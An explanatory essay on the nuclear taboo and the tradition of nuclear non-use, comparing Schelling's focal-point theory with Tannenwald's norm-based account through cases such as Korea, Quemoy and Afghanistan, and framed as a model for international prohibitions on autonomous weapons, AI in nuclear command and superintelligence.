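# The nuclear taboo and the tradition of non-use as models for restraint in AI

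## What are the nuclear taboo and the tradition of non-use?

No state has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The tradition of non-use is this record together with the shared expectation that it will continue. The nuclear taboo, as the political scientist Nina Tannenwald uses the phrase, is a shared belief that using nuclear weapons, and above all using them first, is wrong and abhorrent. The taboo is a stronger idea than the tradition, which could exist among states that had no moral objection to using nuclear weapons.

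### The record since 1945

American aircraft dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and another on Nagasaki three days later. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since. "Non-use" means only that states have not exploded one against an enemy. They have still set off more than two thousand in tests, moved them during crises and threatened enemies with them. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Thomas Schelling (2005) remarked that states had used the weapons successfully all along, for influence.

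Few people expected a tradition of non-use to develop. Eryn MacDonald (2022), in *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?*, writes that at the start of the atomic age people generally expected nuclear weapons to be just another weapon and to spread to any state able to build them. The New York Times carried a front-page warning in 1960 from C. P. Snow, a British novelist, who called thermonuclear war within ten years a "mathematical certainty" unless governments made deep cuts in their arsenals. Schelling, who was working on nuclear strategy at the time, remembered that nobody seemed to find the statement extravagant.

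Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, that the nine together held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, about 9,745 of them in military stockpiles for potential use.

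The record of non-use still stood at the end of 2026, despite some alarms. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, President Vladimir Putin threatened consequences never seen before, and three days later he put his strategic nuclear forces on a higher state of readiness. Pavel Podvig's *The limits of nuclear threats* (2026) describes an almost universal pushback, after which Russian officials denied any plan to use the weapons in Ukraine. In November 2026 Putin, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. Such declarations are easy to make, and Putin himself pointed out that this one would not force any country to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

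Treaties signed by nuclear-armed states explain little of why nuclear weapons have gone unused in war for eighty-one years. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which states adopted in 2017, bans both use and the threat of use, and it has 75 member states according to nuclear-news' *‘Nuclear weapons do not make us safer’* (2026). But MacDonald noted in 2022 that no state with nuclear weapons had signed it. New START, the last treaty capping American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and it limited the number of weapons but not their use.

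### Deterrence, and the gap it leaves

The usual explanation for non-use is deterrence, which means restraint caused by fear of retaliation. If the victim of a nuclear attack would have enough weapons left to strike back, and the attacker believes that it would do so, the attacker stands to lose far more than it could gain, so it holds off. This explanation assumes that both sides want to survive, but not that either thinks nuclear weapons are immoral.

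For rivals who both have the bomb this is a good explanation. Schelling thought that the prospect of retaliation had made starting a nuclear war look unwise to Washington and Moscow except in the worst imaginable emergency, and that such an emergency never came. Matthew Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, a set of Harvard lecture slides, likewise grants that deterrence makes a rational decision to begin a nuclear war hard to imagine. (He adds that accidents, miscalculation and false information are another matter.)

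But nuclear states have mostly fought opponents without nuclear weapons. The United States fought North Korea and China to a stalemate in Korea and lost in Vietnam; Israel, which by most accounts already had a few bombs, faced Egyptian troops across the Suez Canal in 1973; Britain fought Argentina over the Falkland Islands in 1982; and the Soviet Union lost a decade-long war in Afghanistan. None of these opponents could have responded to a nuclear strike with one of their own. The journal article *Nuclear Shibboleths* (2025) notes that President Eisenhower's administration seriously considered using atomic weapons to end the Korean War.

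This gap is real, but the list of wars makes it look wider than it is, because an opponent without nuclear weapons may have an ally that has them. The Soviet Union backed North Korea and China in 1950, a year after its first nuclear test, and Egypt in 1973, so an attacker had some reason to fear retaliation. Bunn accounts for such allies when he lists, among the ways a leader might deliberately choose nuclear use, an attack on a non-nuclear state "without a nuclear ally". By that stricter test, the clear cases are Argentina and the Afghan guerrillas. Even there, the temptation was weak for other reasons, since Britain could win with conventional forces and guerrillas scattered over mountains make poor targets for an atomic bomb.

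The war in Ukraine has added a case that is harder to explain away. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones attacked the airfields where Russia keeps strategic bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. By Ukraine's count, they damaged 41 aircraft, at least ten of them beyond repair. Rose Gottemoeller, a former deputy secretary general of NATO, notes that Russia's published doctrine allowed a nuclear response to threats this serious, but Russia did not respond that way. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and belongs to no nuclear alliance, although its main supporters are nuclear-armed. Glavcom's *Ядерна зброя втрачає силу стримування*, a Ukrainian news report on her articles, also gives her account of late 2022, when she believes Putin was weighing nuclear use. Russian officers doubted that a strike would achieve much, and the leaders of China and India, whose support he needed, spoke publicly against it.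 Doubt about military value is a different reason for restraint from deterrence or morality. Fear of losing a partner's respect fits better with the view that disgrace matters, but Xi and Modi might have objected for reasons of their own.

Defining deterrence to include every consequence a leader might fear, such as lost allies, sanctions or a ruined reputation, would cover such cases, but it would also explain any restraint at all. It would obscure why the rest of the world would impose those penalties for a nuclear bomb and not for an equally destructive conventional raid. *Norms and Deterrence* (Price and Tannenwald) examines nuclear and chemical weapons and concludes that deterrence alone does not account for the restraint on either. *The Nuclear Taboo* (Tannenwald 1999) goes further and calls the deterrence explanation "either wrong or incomplete", while allowing that luck played some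 part. "Incomplete" is much easier to defend. Deterrence plausibly explains most of the restraint between Washington and Moscow, but at least some of the remaining cases need another explanation.

### Norm, convention, taboo, tradition

The other possible explanations have four names, which are easy to confuse. Schelling called the restraint a taboo, a convention, a tradition, an inhibition and a curse in a single lecture.

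A norm is a shared standard of how people ought to behave, and others will hold it against anyone who breaks it. Not pushing into a queue is a norm. The police don't enforce it, but you know the people behind you will mind if you push in. MacDonald similarly describes the nuclear norm as an unstated agreement that nobody can enforce and that grows stronger as states keep to it.

A convention is a pattern that each party follows because it expects the others to follow it, whether or not anyone thinks it morally required. Driving on one side of the road is the standard example. Neither side is morally better, so Sweden could switch from left to right overnight in 1967 without abandoning a principle, as long as everyone switched together. Schelling noted that "conventional" in "conventional weapons" can mean ordinary but also suggests something that arises as if by agreement. He held that the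 line between nuclear and other weapons is a convention in this second sense.

People who observe a taboo, such as the one against eating human flesh, would abstain even if they were alone and did not expect their neighbours to abstain. Most would find it odd to be asked for their reasons. MacDonald quotes Tannenwald's definition of a taboo as "a particularly forceful kind of normative prohibition", one that has to do with protecting people from behaviour they see as dangerous. The nuclear taboo bears above all on first use, which here means being the one to break the prohibition. Deterrence needs a standing threat to retaliate, so a taboo on every such threat would condemn the policy of all nine nuclear states. VCDNP's *International Norms, Nuclear Taboo, and the Risk of Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2023), an account of a webinar held by a Vienna research centre, reports that Tannenwald separates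 explicit threats made in a particular crisis from the "background threats" that deterrence involves. She also argues that the taboo reinforces deterrence, since both discourage first use.

A tradition is a practice that gets its authority from having lasted a long time. For nearly a century and a half after George Washington stepped down, no American president served more than two terms, though no law required this. Franklin Roosevelt broke the tradition by winning a third term in 1940, and Americans later wrote the limit into their constitution. *Containing the Atom*, an essay on the American strategist Paul Nitze, argues in its discussion of nuclear weapons that traditions can be overturned but, once recognised, raise the threshold for breaking them. It judges the tradition of non-use arguably less constraining than a universal and unquestioned taboo would be.

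Observers cannot tell these apart while everyone complies, but the differences show when someone is tempted not to. Tannenwald concedes in her later work that theorists who explain states by their interests could easily accommodate a taboo, by treating it as a sensible social convention about weapons that are uniquely destructive and that no one can defend against.

Pickaxe Mountain is an underground site in Iran with links to the country's nuclear programme. In *What a US nuclear strike on Iran’s Pickaxe Mountain could look like*, Ellie Cook (2026) reports estimates that its core lies as much as 100 metres down, where even the largest American non-nuclear bombs would have difficulty reaching it. The United States did not attack the site in the war of June 2025 or in the months of attacks that began in February 2026, and Cook considers a nuclear strike very unlikely. But a military planner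 could argue for one, because conventional bombs might fail and Iran has no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. The case therefore raises the question of what would hold a president back.

Fear of nuclear retaliation would do little to restrain a president, at least directly. If non-use is a convention, the president has to weigh the consequences of breaking it. Analysts whom Cook cites say that an American strike could encourage other nuclear powers to use their own weapons and push more states to acquire them, both serious consequences. But a president who believed that Russia was about to use a nuclear weapon anyway, or that nobody would follow the American example, would no longer have that reason for restraint. The driving example is a little misleading here, because someone who drives on the wrong side of the road crashes within minutes, while a state that uses a nuclear weapon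 on a weak opponent may not suffer for years, and much of the suffering may fall on other people.

If non-use is a taboo, a president who shares it would not weigh the advantages and disadvantages of a nuclear strike, because the strike would be wrong even if the advantages were greater. A president who does not share it still has to deal with generals, allies and voters who do. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, was in this position. In 1953 he told the National Security Council that the moral distinction between atomic and other weapons was false and that the government should break it down. Schelling commented that Dulles evidently took the restraints to be real all the same. If non-use is a tradition, the president would know that a strike would end eighty-one years of non-use and would want a very good reason for it, though leaders trying to win a war sometimes think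 they have one.

The terms also imply different outcomes after a violation. People follow a convention because others do, so a conspicuous violation that benefits the violator directly threatens it. A taboo can survive being broken. After a 1972 plane crash in the Andes, the survivors stayed alive by eating the dead. Many people forgave them, and cannibalism is no more acceptable now than it was before. A tradition, in the sense of an unbroken record, ends by definition at the first violation, and it is unclear whether anything like the old expectation would return.

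### Why the nuclear case attracts people who worry about AI

Campaigners, researchers and some governments have proposed prohibitions in three areas of AI. One would cover autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Another would keep AI out of decisions in nuclear command, the people, procedures, sensors and communications that states use to watch for nuclear attack and to order the use of nuclear weapons. Analysts believe that AI in nuclear command is so far limited to support work such as maintenance and monitoring, according to The News' *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse*. The most ambitious would forbid developing superintelligence, AI that would far exceed humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

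All of these would have to bind rivals who distrust each other and expect to gain from going ahead, with no world authority to punish cheating. The nuclear record is the best single reply to the common first reaction that this cannot work. States that were preparing to destroy one another went through several humiliating wars without using nuclear weapons, whose military effectiveness, as Schelling stressed, nobody ever doubted. They had no treaty against use, and the weapons were already built and ready. Because a nuclear explosion in war would be impossible to hide or mistake for anything else, each state could be sure that the others were still holding back.

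## How does Schelling explain non-use?

Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining, thought of non-use as a bargain that enemies had struck without negotiating. They settled on the limit that was easiest to recognise, using no nuclear weapons at all, and each year they kept to it gave them more to lose by breaking it. He described the unspoken bargain in a 1960 book, when nuclear weapons had gone unused for fifteen years. The idea that this record had itself become valuable comes mostly from his 2005 Nobel lecture.

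### Finding a limit without talking

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, started from the problem of two enemies in a war that neither wants to fight with everything it has. Both would gain from limits, but they can hardly negotiate them, because communication is poor, neither side trusts the other's promises, and a government that proposes limits may look frightened. Each side therefore has to guess which limits the other will respect, and hope that the other makes the same guess.

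To find out how well people do this, Schelling set puzzles for what he admitted was an unscientific sample. In the simplest, two people won a prize if they both named the same side of a coin; 36 people said heads and 6 said tails. In another, they had to meet somebody in New York without knowing where or when. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. People chose the booth because they expected the other person to choose it and knew that person was making the same guess about them, even though many other places would have served as well.

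An option that stands out like this is a focal point. It has to be unique as well as prominent. Schelling gave people a map and asked them to imagine that they had parachuted into the area and had to find a partner with the same map. When the map had one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who headed for the house all met, while the four who headed for a crossroads each picked a different one. When the map had many houses and one crossroads, people went to the crossroads.

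People will even accept a focal point that leaves them worse off than some other agreement would. In one game three players, A, B and C, each wrote down the three letters in some order, and they won money only if all three lists matched. The player whose letter came first got $3, the next got $2 and the last got $1. Fourteen of the sixteen C players wrote the letters in alphabetical order, which gave them the smallest share, because they had no reason to expect the others to write anything else.

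Puzzles like these show that people can coordinate without communicating, but they are much weaker evidence about whether armies will do so. Schelling recognized this, and thought the actual limits of the Korean War were better evidence that wars could stay limited. He thought the puzzles mainly helped in working out where such limits would lie.

### Why "none" works and "a few" does not

A limit is hard to hold when the acts on either side of it differ only in degree. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling (1966) illustrated this with a child whose parent has told him not to go into the water. The child puts only his feet in, argues that he is not "in" the water, and goes a little further each time the parent gives way, until the parent is calling to him not to swim out of sight. A bright line marks a difference in kind, so it is plain when someone has crossed it. Soldiers who retreat to a river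 can expect the enemy to believe they will make a stand there. If they retreat a little beyond it, there is no obvious place for them to stop.

Most of the limits in the Korean War were bright lines. The United States did not use nuclear weapons or bomb across the Yalu, the river between North Korea and China. The other side did not attack bases in Japan, and it attacked American ships at sea only from the shore. It also did not bomb South Korea, even the vital port area of Pusan. *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, an Isegoria blog post that quotes Schelling's 1966 book at length, includes this list.

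By the end of the 1950s engineers could make a nuclear weapon with a smaller yield, or explosive power, than the largest conventional bombs, and some military planners concluded that small ones were simply a better kind of artillery. Schelling accepted that the physical difference had almost disappeared, but he thought this made the line at zero use more important. When sizes and targets vary continuously, no upper limit is more obvious than the next. A general who proposed "nothing above two kilotons, and only against troops in the field" would have to explain why the limit was not three kilotons, and why the bridge the troops were about to cross was off limits. The only limit obvious enough to go without saying was "no size, on any target".

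Schelling proposed a test in which several people separately write out a limit on the use of nuclear weapons, in as much detail as they like, and win a prize only if they all write the same one. He predicted that people who wrote a simple limit such as "none" would match others, and that people who wrote elaborate limits would match few or no others. He did not report running the test.

A hypothetical example shows how much a focal point could help. Suppose that two sides, without communicating, each choose one of ten yield limits, including zero, and that a limit holds only if both choose it. If they choose at random, they will match about 10 times in 100. If zero stands out, so that each side picks it nine times in ten, both will pick it about 81 times in 100 (0.9 × 0.9), even though their interests haven't changed. The gain depends on how clearly zero stands out. If each side picks it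 only seven times in ten, both will pick it about 49 times in 100.

During the Berlin crisis, Schelling also worried about the lack of stopping places above zero. In July 1961, when the Soviet Union was threatening the Western position in the city, he sent President Kennedy a memo on nuclear strategy. Even after *The Strategy of Conflict*, he did not oppose every nuclear threat, and the memo dealt with how to use the weapons to coerce. But he saw serious problems in using them as ordinary battlefield weapons. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on his strategic thought, says he expected such fighting either to pause or to escalate to general war.

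### Dulles, Eisenhower and Johnson

A government cannot abolish a limit by announcement if the limit has force only because each side expects the other to respect it. Eisenhower's administration tried for about two years to abolish the limit on nuclear weapons this way. Dulles complained in February 1953 about the "false" distinction between atomic and other weapons, and in October he said that "somehow or other we must manage to remove the taboo". A few weeks later Eisenhower approved a policy document that made nuclear weapons as available in wartime as other munitions. Some months after that, the United States took the position at a closed NATO meeting that the weapons had become conventional. In March 1955, during a crisis over Quemoy, a small island off the Chinese coast held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan, Eisenhower said in public that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons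 on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else".

Schelling took these quotations from a history by McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's former national security adviser, and agreed with him that the last was more an exhortation than a decision. Schelling commented more generally that unspoken conventions can be harder to destroy than written ones because they exist in people's minds and not on paper that someone can tear up. A president can withdraw from a treaty by sending a letter, but Eisenhower could not make the Chinese, the British or his own voters regard atomic shells as ordinary ammunition.

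Using the weapons might have convinced them, and Dulles seems to have understood this. In 1954, when Vietnamese forces were besieging the French at Dien Bien Phu, he and Admiral Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, discussed using atomic bombs to save the garrison. Bundy suggests that they also hoped to make atomic bombs acceptable for later use. Quemoy might have been a better opportunity. American forces would have fired short-range weapons at an invasion fleet, or at troops on beaches with no civilians nearby. Schelling thought that Eisenhower might have authorised this and that European allies might have approved. The United States made a show of shipping nuclear artillery to Taiwan, but China did not invade, so nobody had to decide whether to use it. The tradition was then less than ten years old, and it survived partly because its opponents never got a convenient occasion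 to break it.

Lyndon Johnson took the opposite view in September 1964. He said that there was no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon, that "for 19 peril-filled years no nation has loosed the atom against another", and that to do so now would be "a political decision of the highest order". Schelling was interested in the number of years. A bomb has the same effects on a battlefield however long nuclear weapons have gone unused, so a planner who cared only about military effectiveness would have no reason to count the years. By counting them, Johnson implied that the United States, perhaps together with the other nuclear powers, had built up an investment that a single use would destroy. Johnson was also running for president against Barry Goldwater, whom Democrats accused of being reckless about nuclear weapons, so he had other reasons to say this, but he must still have expected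 voters to find it persuasive.

Officials seem to have been reluctant already by then. In an interview with WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, a participant in crisis games of the early 1960s recalled expecting that it would be easy to invent situations that drove the two teams to the brink of nuclear war. Over many games, the teams rarely came close to using nuclear weapons. This is weak evidence about what they would have done in a war, because players have no real army about to lose, though it is also easier to be reckless in a game.

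### What an unbroken record is worth

Schelling called the tradition an asset, and another example with invented numbers illustrates what this could mean. Suppose a president would gain 10 units from using a nuclear weapon today, perhaps by ending a war sooner, and a later nuclear war would mean a loss of 1,000 units. The chance of such a war is 0.1% a year while the tradition lasts and 1% a year once somebody has broken it. Breaking the tradition therefore raises the expected loss from 1 unit a year to 10, an extra 9 units every year from next year onwards.

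Most people count a future loss for less than a present one. With a discount factor of 0.95, a loss next year counts for 95% of the same loss today, a loss in two years for 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, and so on. Added up for ever, these weights come to 0.95 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 19. The future loss is then worth 9 × 19 = 171 today, against a gain of 10, so restraint pays. (This counts each year's risk separately, as if one nuclear war had no effect on the chance of another. If the calculation stops at the first war, the loss is about 141, which leads to the same decision.)

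The calculation assumes that other governments learn of the use. If they did not, their expectations would not change, the yearly risk would stay at 0.1%, and the president would gain the 10 units without any loss. It also assumes that the president counts the whole loss. A government that expected to suffer only a twentieth of it would count about 8.6 units (171 ÷ 20), which is less than the 10 it would gain, and would go ahead.

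The example also shows why a young tradition is fragile. Suppose that in 1950, after only five years of non-use, people had thought nuclear weapons were very likely to be used again, so that the yearly chance of a costly nuclear war was already 0.95%. Breaking the record would have raised it to 1%, which adds half a unit a year, or 9.5 in total, so a gain of 10 would have been just enough to justify it. This fits what Schelling remembered of that year. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, flew to Washington to plead with Truman not to use nuclear weapons in Korea, and there were plenty of reasons not to. But Schelling could not recall the American government or public giving much thought to the danger of showing that the weapons were usable and so losing the chance to establish the tradition that existed by 1964.

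The Soviet defeat in Afghanistan impressed Schelling more than any other case. He said he never read or heard any public discussion of the possibility that the Soviet Union would use nuclear weapons to avoid defeat. Few strategists in the 1950s or 1960s would have predicted this. Schelling concluded that Soviet leaders had absorbed the same inhibition as the Americans, to the point where nuclear use "wouldn't even have been thought of".

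This does not fit easily with the idea of an asset. A leader protecting an asset has to consider spending it and decide not to, while a leader to whom the idea never occurs is following a habit or obeying a prohibition. Schelling could fairly reply that a sensible policy often becomes a habit after forty years. The Soviet leaders also did not debate their military options in public, so the silence Schelling noticed is better evidence of what outsiders expected of them than of what they discussed among themselves. But outsiders' expectations are a large part of what he meant by a convention.

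### Guarding the firebreak

Strategists call the gap between conventional and nuclear weapons a firebreak, after the strips of cleared land that forest fires cannot easily cross. If this gap keeps wars from becoming nuclear, then anything that narrows it is dangerous, even if it looks harmless or humane.

The neutron bomb is the clearest example. It is a small nuclear weapon that kills with radiation at distances where its blast and heat are fairly weak, so it destroys fewer buildings. American officials and experts argued over it in the early 1960s and again in the 1970s under President Carter, when the opposition was strong enough to keep it out of production. Ronald Reagan ordered production in 1981. Opponents argued that its limited damage would tempt commanders to use it where they would never use a larger weapon, and that once they had used it there would be no clear place to stop.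 Schelling considered this argument valid, "whether or not it deserved to be decisive". The argument makes sense if the aim is to keep a clear line against any nuclear use, even though a smaller weapon might cause less suffering in a single battle.

People objected to peaceful nuclear explosions for the same reason. Engineers had proposed using them to blast new river beds in northern Russia, a bypass canal for the Nile, and harbours in developing countries. Schelling thought the decisive objection was that such projects would get the world used to nuclear explosions. A 1970s proposal would have generated electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns to make steam. The American arms controllers and energy analysts he knew all dismissed it without argument, as if the objection were too obvious to state.

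In 1960 Schelling argued that the United States could either weaken or strengthen the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. If it wanted more freedom to use nuclear weapons, he wrote, it should wear the distinction down, and a large programme of earth-moving with "nuclear dynamite" might help. If it wanted to strengthen the distinction, an agreement to suspend nuclear tests would probably help, and even long discussions about one might. He left the choice to readers, since it depended on whether they saw the line as something useful that the United States shared with the Soviet Union or as a nuisance. By 2005 he had taken a side, saying that keeping the line was obviously in the American interest.

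Schelling supported the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which the United States Senate rejected in 1999. The treaty bans only test explosions, but he thought that if nearly two hundred countries ratified it, the symbolic effect would add enormously to the convention against use. Any country that then used a nuclear weapon would look even more like it had broken faith with all the others. He knew of no stronger argument for the treaty, and had never heard either side make this one. The argument is plausible, but the tradition developed while states were still testing, so a ban can't be necessary to it. Test sites are remote, which may have helped people see tests as different from attacks.

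Governments also strengthened the line without admitting it. From 1962 Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, pressed the NATO allies to build up expensive conventional forces so that they could defend Europe without nuclear weapons. Throughout the 1960s Soviet officials insisted that a war in Europe was bound to go nuclear, yet they spent heavily on aircraft that could deliver conventional bombs there, which would have been useless in such a war. Schelling called this a remarkable case of arms control that neither side acknowledged, as real as if the two had signed a treaty. The Soviet Union may have had other reasons to buy the aircraft, since generals tend to want more and it had other possible enemies. But both sides ended up able to fight a large war in Europe without nuclear weapons, and neither could have kept to the limit otherwise.

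The build-up also partly answers a common objection. Krepon's *Tom Schelling, Mini-Nukes and the Nuclear Taboo* reprinted parts of the lecture on an arms control website, and one reader replied that no country would plan for nuclear first use if the taboo were real. This is a fair objection to a taboo in the strict sense, but it is weaker against a convention, since the Soviet government denied that there was any such limit while paying for the forces it would need to observe it.

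### Could a broken tradition mend?

In 1960 Schelling thought that the main inhibition against using nuclear weapons might disappear immediately after a first use, since it is hard to imagine both sides treating them as different from other weapons in the next war after one side had used some in the last. He argued that if the United States used them to defend Quemoy, it should worry more about the precedent than about Quemoy, because the manner of the first use would shape every limited nuclear war that followed. He compared this to a pupil suddenly pulling a switchblade on a teacher during an argument, when the knife becomes more important than whatever they were arguing about.

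He was less sure in the lecture, where he asked what would have happened if someone had broken the tradition early. If Truman had used nuclear weapons against the Chinese in Korea, would Nixon in 1970 have been as impressed by nineteen years of non-use as Johnson was in 1964? If Nixon had then used a few in Vietnam, would the Soviet Union have used them in Afghanistan, or Margaret Thatcher in the Falklands? And would Israel have resisted the temptation to use them against the Egyptian beachheads in 1973?

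Schelling considered what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been used again. "The answer surely is that we do not know", he said, and he described two possibilities. The horror of Hiroshima might have repeated itself, and the curse would have returned with even more weight. Or the weapons might have proved useful, especially against an enemy that had none, and people might have said that they had saved lives on both sides. Much might have depended on whether the user had kept to military targets or had been plainly defending itself. This implies that a nuclear attack that killed a hundred thousand civilians might damage the tradition less than one that sank an invasion fleet and won the war, because other governments would be more tempted to copy the second.

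Schelling saw a similar danger in South Asia. Fear of retaliation might restrain India and Pakistan as it had restrained the United States and the Soviet Union, but an emergency might tempt one of them into "some limited experiment with the weapons", and no one could predict from earlier cases what would happen next.

### Why this line?

Schelling wrote about moral feeling as well as calculation. He described a taboo, a curse, and the abhorrence and revulsion that people feel for nuclear weapons, and he quoted with approval the physicist Alvin Weinberg's hope that Hiroshima was becoming sacred. He also reported that many people, when asked what was so terrible about a small nuclear bomb, answered in effect that anyone who had to ask would not understand. Tannenwald could have used most of this vocabulary, but Schelling did not base his explanation on revulsion. In 1960 he acknowledged a worldwide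 revulsion against nuclear weapons as a political fact, then set it aside to look for "another basis" for the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons. He found it in what each side expects of the other. On his account, revulsion can help make a line stand out, but the line would restrain governments even if none of them felt any revulsion, as long as each believed the others would keep to it.

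Schelling is less convincing on why the line fell between nuclear and conventional weapons. In the lecture he said that nuclear weapons are unique largely because people perceive them as unique. That explains why the line lasts, but not how people came to see nuclear weapons that way. In 1960 he already described a powerful tradition that atomic weapons were different, even though the only two ever used in war had been used on cities and the American government had spent years denying that they were special.

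The line could have been drawn between soldiers and civilians instead. That old distinction is also a difference in kind, and Eisenhower appealed to it when he spoke of "strictly military targets". Governments could also have drawn a line by size, banning hydrogen bombs and accepting other nuclear weapons. Hydrogen bombs, which the United States first tested in 1952, can be hundreds of times more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb. Many planners thought that the taboo should apply only to weapons on the scale of Hiroshima or larger. Schelling's theory partly explains why these lines did badly. Commanders can argue about whether a railway yard is a military target, and weapons come in all sizes between the smallest bomb and the largest. But people argue about the nuclear line too, as Dulles did.

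In the 1991 Gulf War, the line that mattered might have been the one between conventional and unconventional weapons, rather than the one between nuclear weapons and all others. Iraq had chemical weapons, which were classed with nuclear ones as "unconventional". Schelling was confident that if Iraq had used them with devastating effect on American troops, and the president had thought it essential to go beyond conventional weapons in reply, the choice would have been battlefield nuclear weapons rather than chemical ones. American forces had the training and equipment for nuclear weapons, and soldiers traditionally despise poison. The nuclear reply would have stayed within the category of unconventional weapons, which Iraq would already have used.

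A focal point depends on what people have learned to notice. Schelling's subjects chose Grand Central Station because they came from New Haven, and trains from there to New York arrive at that station. A group from somewhere else might well have chosen differently. *The Strategy of Conflict* explains in detail how a conspicuous limit can hold between enemies who never discuss it, but it explains much less about how millions of people came to see a small atomic shell and the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima as the same kind of thing.

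## How does Tannenwald explain non-use?

Tannenwald argues that people created the line Schelling described by persuading others that using any nuclear weapon is wrong. Campaigners, diplomats from states without the bomb and a few leaders of states with it did most of the persuading. Later leaders held back partly because they shared this belief and partly because they knew that voters and allies did. She tested this explanation on four American wars in a 1999 article, traced the origins of the belief in a 2005 article, and combined the two articles' work in a 2007 book.

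### A belief, not a habit

Tannenwald recognises that a record of non-use does not prove that anyone thinks nuclear use is wrong. If the United States had run out of bombs in 1946, it would have used none in 1947, regardless of whether it thought using them was wrong.

Tannenwald argues that nobody can explain the whole pattern of non-use without the taboo, and that without it some state would probably have used nuclear weapons again during the Cold War. The second claim is counterfactual, so it can only be more or less plausible. She does not claim that the taboo is the only reason for non-use, or even that it explains most of it.

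Tannenwald admits that "taboo" is an imperfect word. Nuclear states openly own the weapons and train to fire them, while Hindus who don't eat beef don't keep a supply of it for emergencies. The prohibition was new and contested in the early 1950s, and she thinks it became more like a taboo over time. She keeps the word because officials used it, and because people who believe something is forbidden behave differently from people who don't.

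In her 2007 book, Tannenwald also asks why nuclear weapons have so often failed to deter countries that had none. China attacked American troops in Korea, Argentina seized the Falklands from Britain, and Iraq fired missiles at Israel in 1991. She suggests that the attackers knew how the world felt about nuclear weapons and expected their enemies not to use them. The attackers may also have thought the stakes were too small for a nuclear reply, so these cases offer only limited support for her explanation.

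### Three effects

Tannenwald calls a rule's effect regulative when it restrains something people would do without the rule. A rule against talking with your mouth full has this effect, since people ate before anybody made it. In the nuclear case, the regulative effect is the rule against using the weapons first. Dulles wanted the option of using atomic bombs, but in March 1953 he told the National Security Council that the United States could not use one "in the present state of world opinion".

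Other rules create the thing they govern, as the rules of chess create checkmate. Such rules have a constitutive effect, which means they shape the categories people think in and their idea of who they are. The taboo helped to define "weapons of mass destruction", a category that groups a small atomic shell with nerve gas and anthrax rather than with a conventional shell of similar power. It also became part of what people mean by a civilised state. During the Gulf War the French president, François Mitterrand, rejected nuclear weapons as "barbarian methods". A leader who thinks like this rejects them because he thinks using them would make his country a different kind of country, not because he fears a penalty.

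The taboo has a permissive effect because people who regard one class of weapons as uniquely terrible may look less hard at everything else. In the Gulf War, American commanders worried that Iraq would use fuel-air explosives, which spread a cloud of fuel and ignite it, but then used them against Iraqi troops. Military officials compared the blast to that of a small nuclear weapon. The coalition also bombed Iraq's electricity and water systems, and large numbers of civilians later died from disease and lack of clean water and medical care. Officials explained that they could do as much damage as a nuclear weapon without the moral objections.

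The permissive effect is the hardest of these to demonstrate. The United States burned down much of Tokyo in March 1945, before there was a nuclear taboo, so Americans did not need one to accept very destructive bombing. But the taboo may later have made it easier to present such bombing as moderate.

### How to find a norm in the archives

Historians find it hard to explain why something did not happen, so Tannenwald asks what officials would have said in private if only material considerations had mattered. They would have discussed targets, the number of bombs, the risk of a wider war and the effect on American interests. If a norm also influenced them, some should have mentioned it, either by citing the harm that other people's disapproval would do or by simply saying that such things are not done. She calls such remarks "taboo talk".

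She also looks at which officials had to justify their position. Officials who doubt a weapon have to make their case if the government regards it as ordinary, but a norm forbidding the weapon shifts the burden of proof to those who want to use it.

Tannenwald's best witnesses are officials who disliked the taboo and complained about it in secret meetings. Politicians often claim moral motives that they do not have, but these officials had nothing to gain by inventing the taboo in private, so their complaints are good evidence that they felt constrained. It is less clear that the taboo was the reason nuclear weapons were not used, since the same officials often had military reasons for holding back as well.

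All of her cases are wars in which the enemy had no nuclear weapons, because mutual deterrence would otherwise explain the result well enough.

### Japan, 1945

American leaders discussed how and where to use the atomic bomb against Japan much more than whether to. They had built it expecting to use it on Germany, and when Germany surrendered they assumed they would use it on Japan as soon as it was ready. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, later wrote that it had seemed as legitimate as any other explosive weapon. The fire raid on Tokyo had killed 80,000 to 100,000 people, at least as many as the Hiroshima bomb killed immediately.

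A few people objected. Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy, questioned the morality of dropping the bomb without warning, and some of the scientists who had worked on it had similar doubts. They failed to change a plan that everybody else took for granted. Tannenwald uses the case as a baseline in which there was no taboo, the objectors bore the burden of proof, and the United States used the weapon. The case alone cannot show that the missing taboo made the difference, because 1945 was also the end of a total war and the United States had the only bombs in the world.

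### Korea, 1950–53

In November 1950 Chinese armies entered the Korean War, drove the Americans back, and for a time looked as if they might push them out of the country. Truman's advisers discussed atomic weapons on and off for about a year. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had military reasons for caution. They had few bombs and wanted to save them for Europe, saw few good targets in Korea, and feared that a disappointing result would make the weapon less frightening elsewhere.

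Other officials worried about foreign opinion. One in the State Department warned that even if an atomic bomb did the same things as conventional bombs, it might have a vastly different effect abroad, where people saw it as "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". Reports came in that Asian and other officials suspected the Americans would use such weapons on Asians but not on Europeans.

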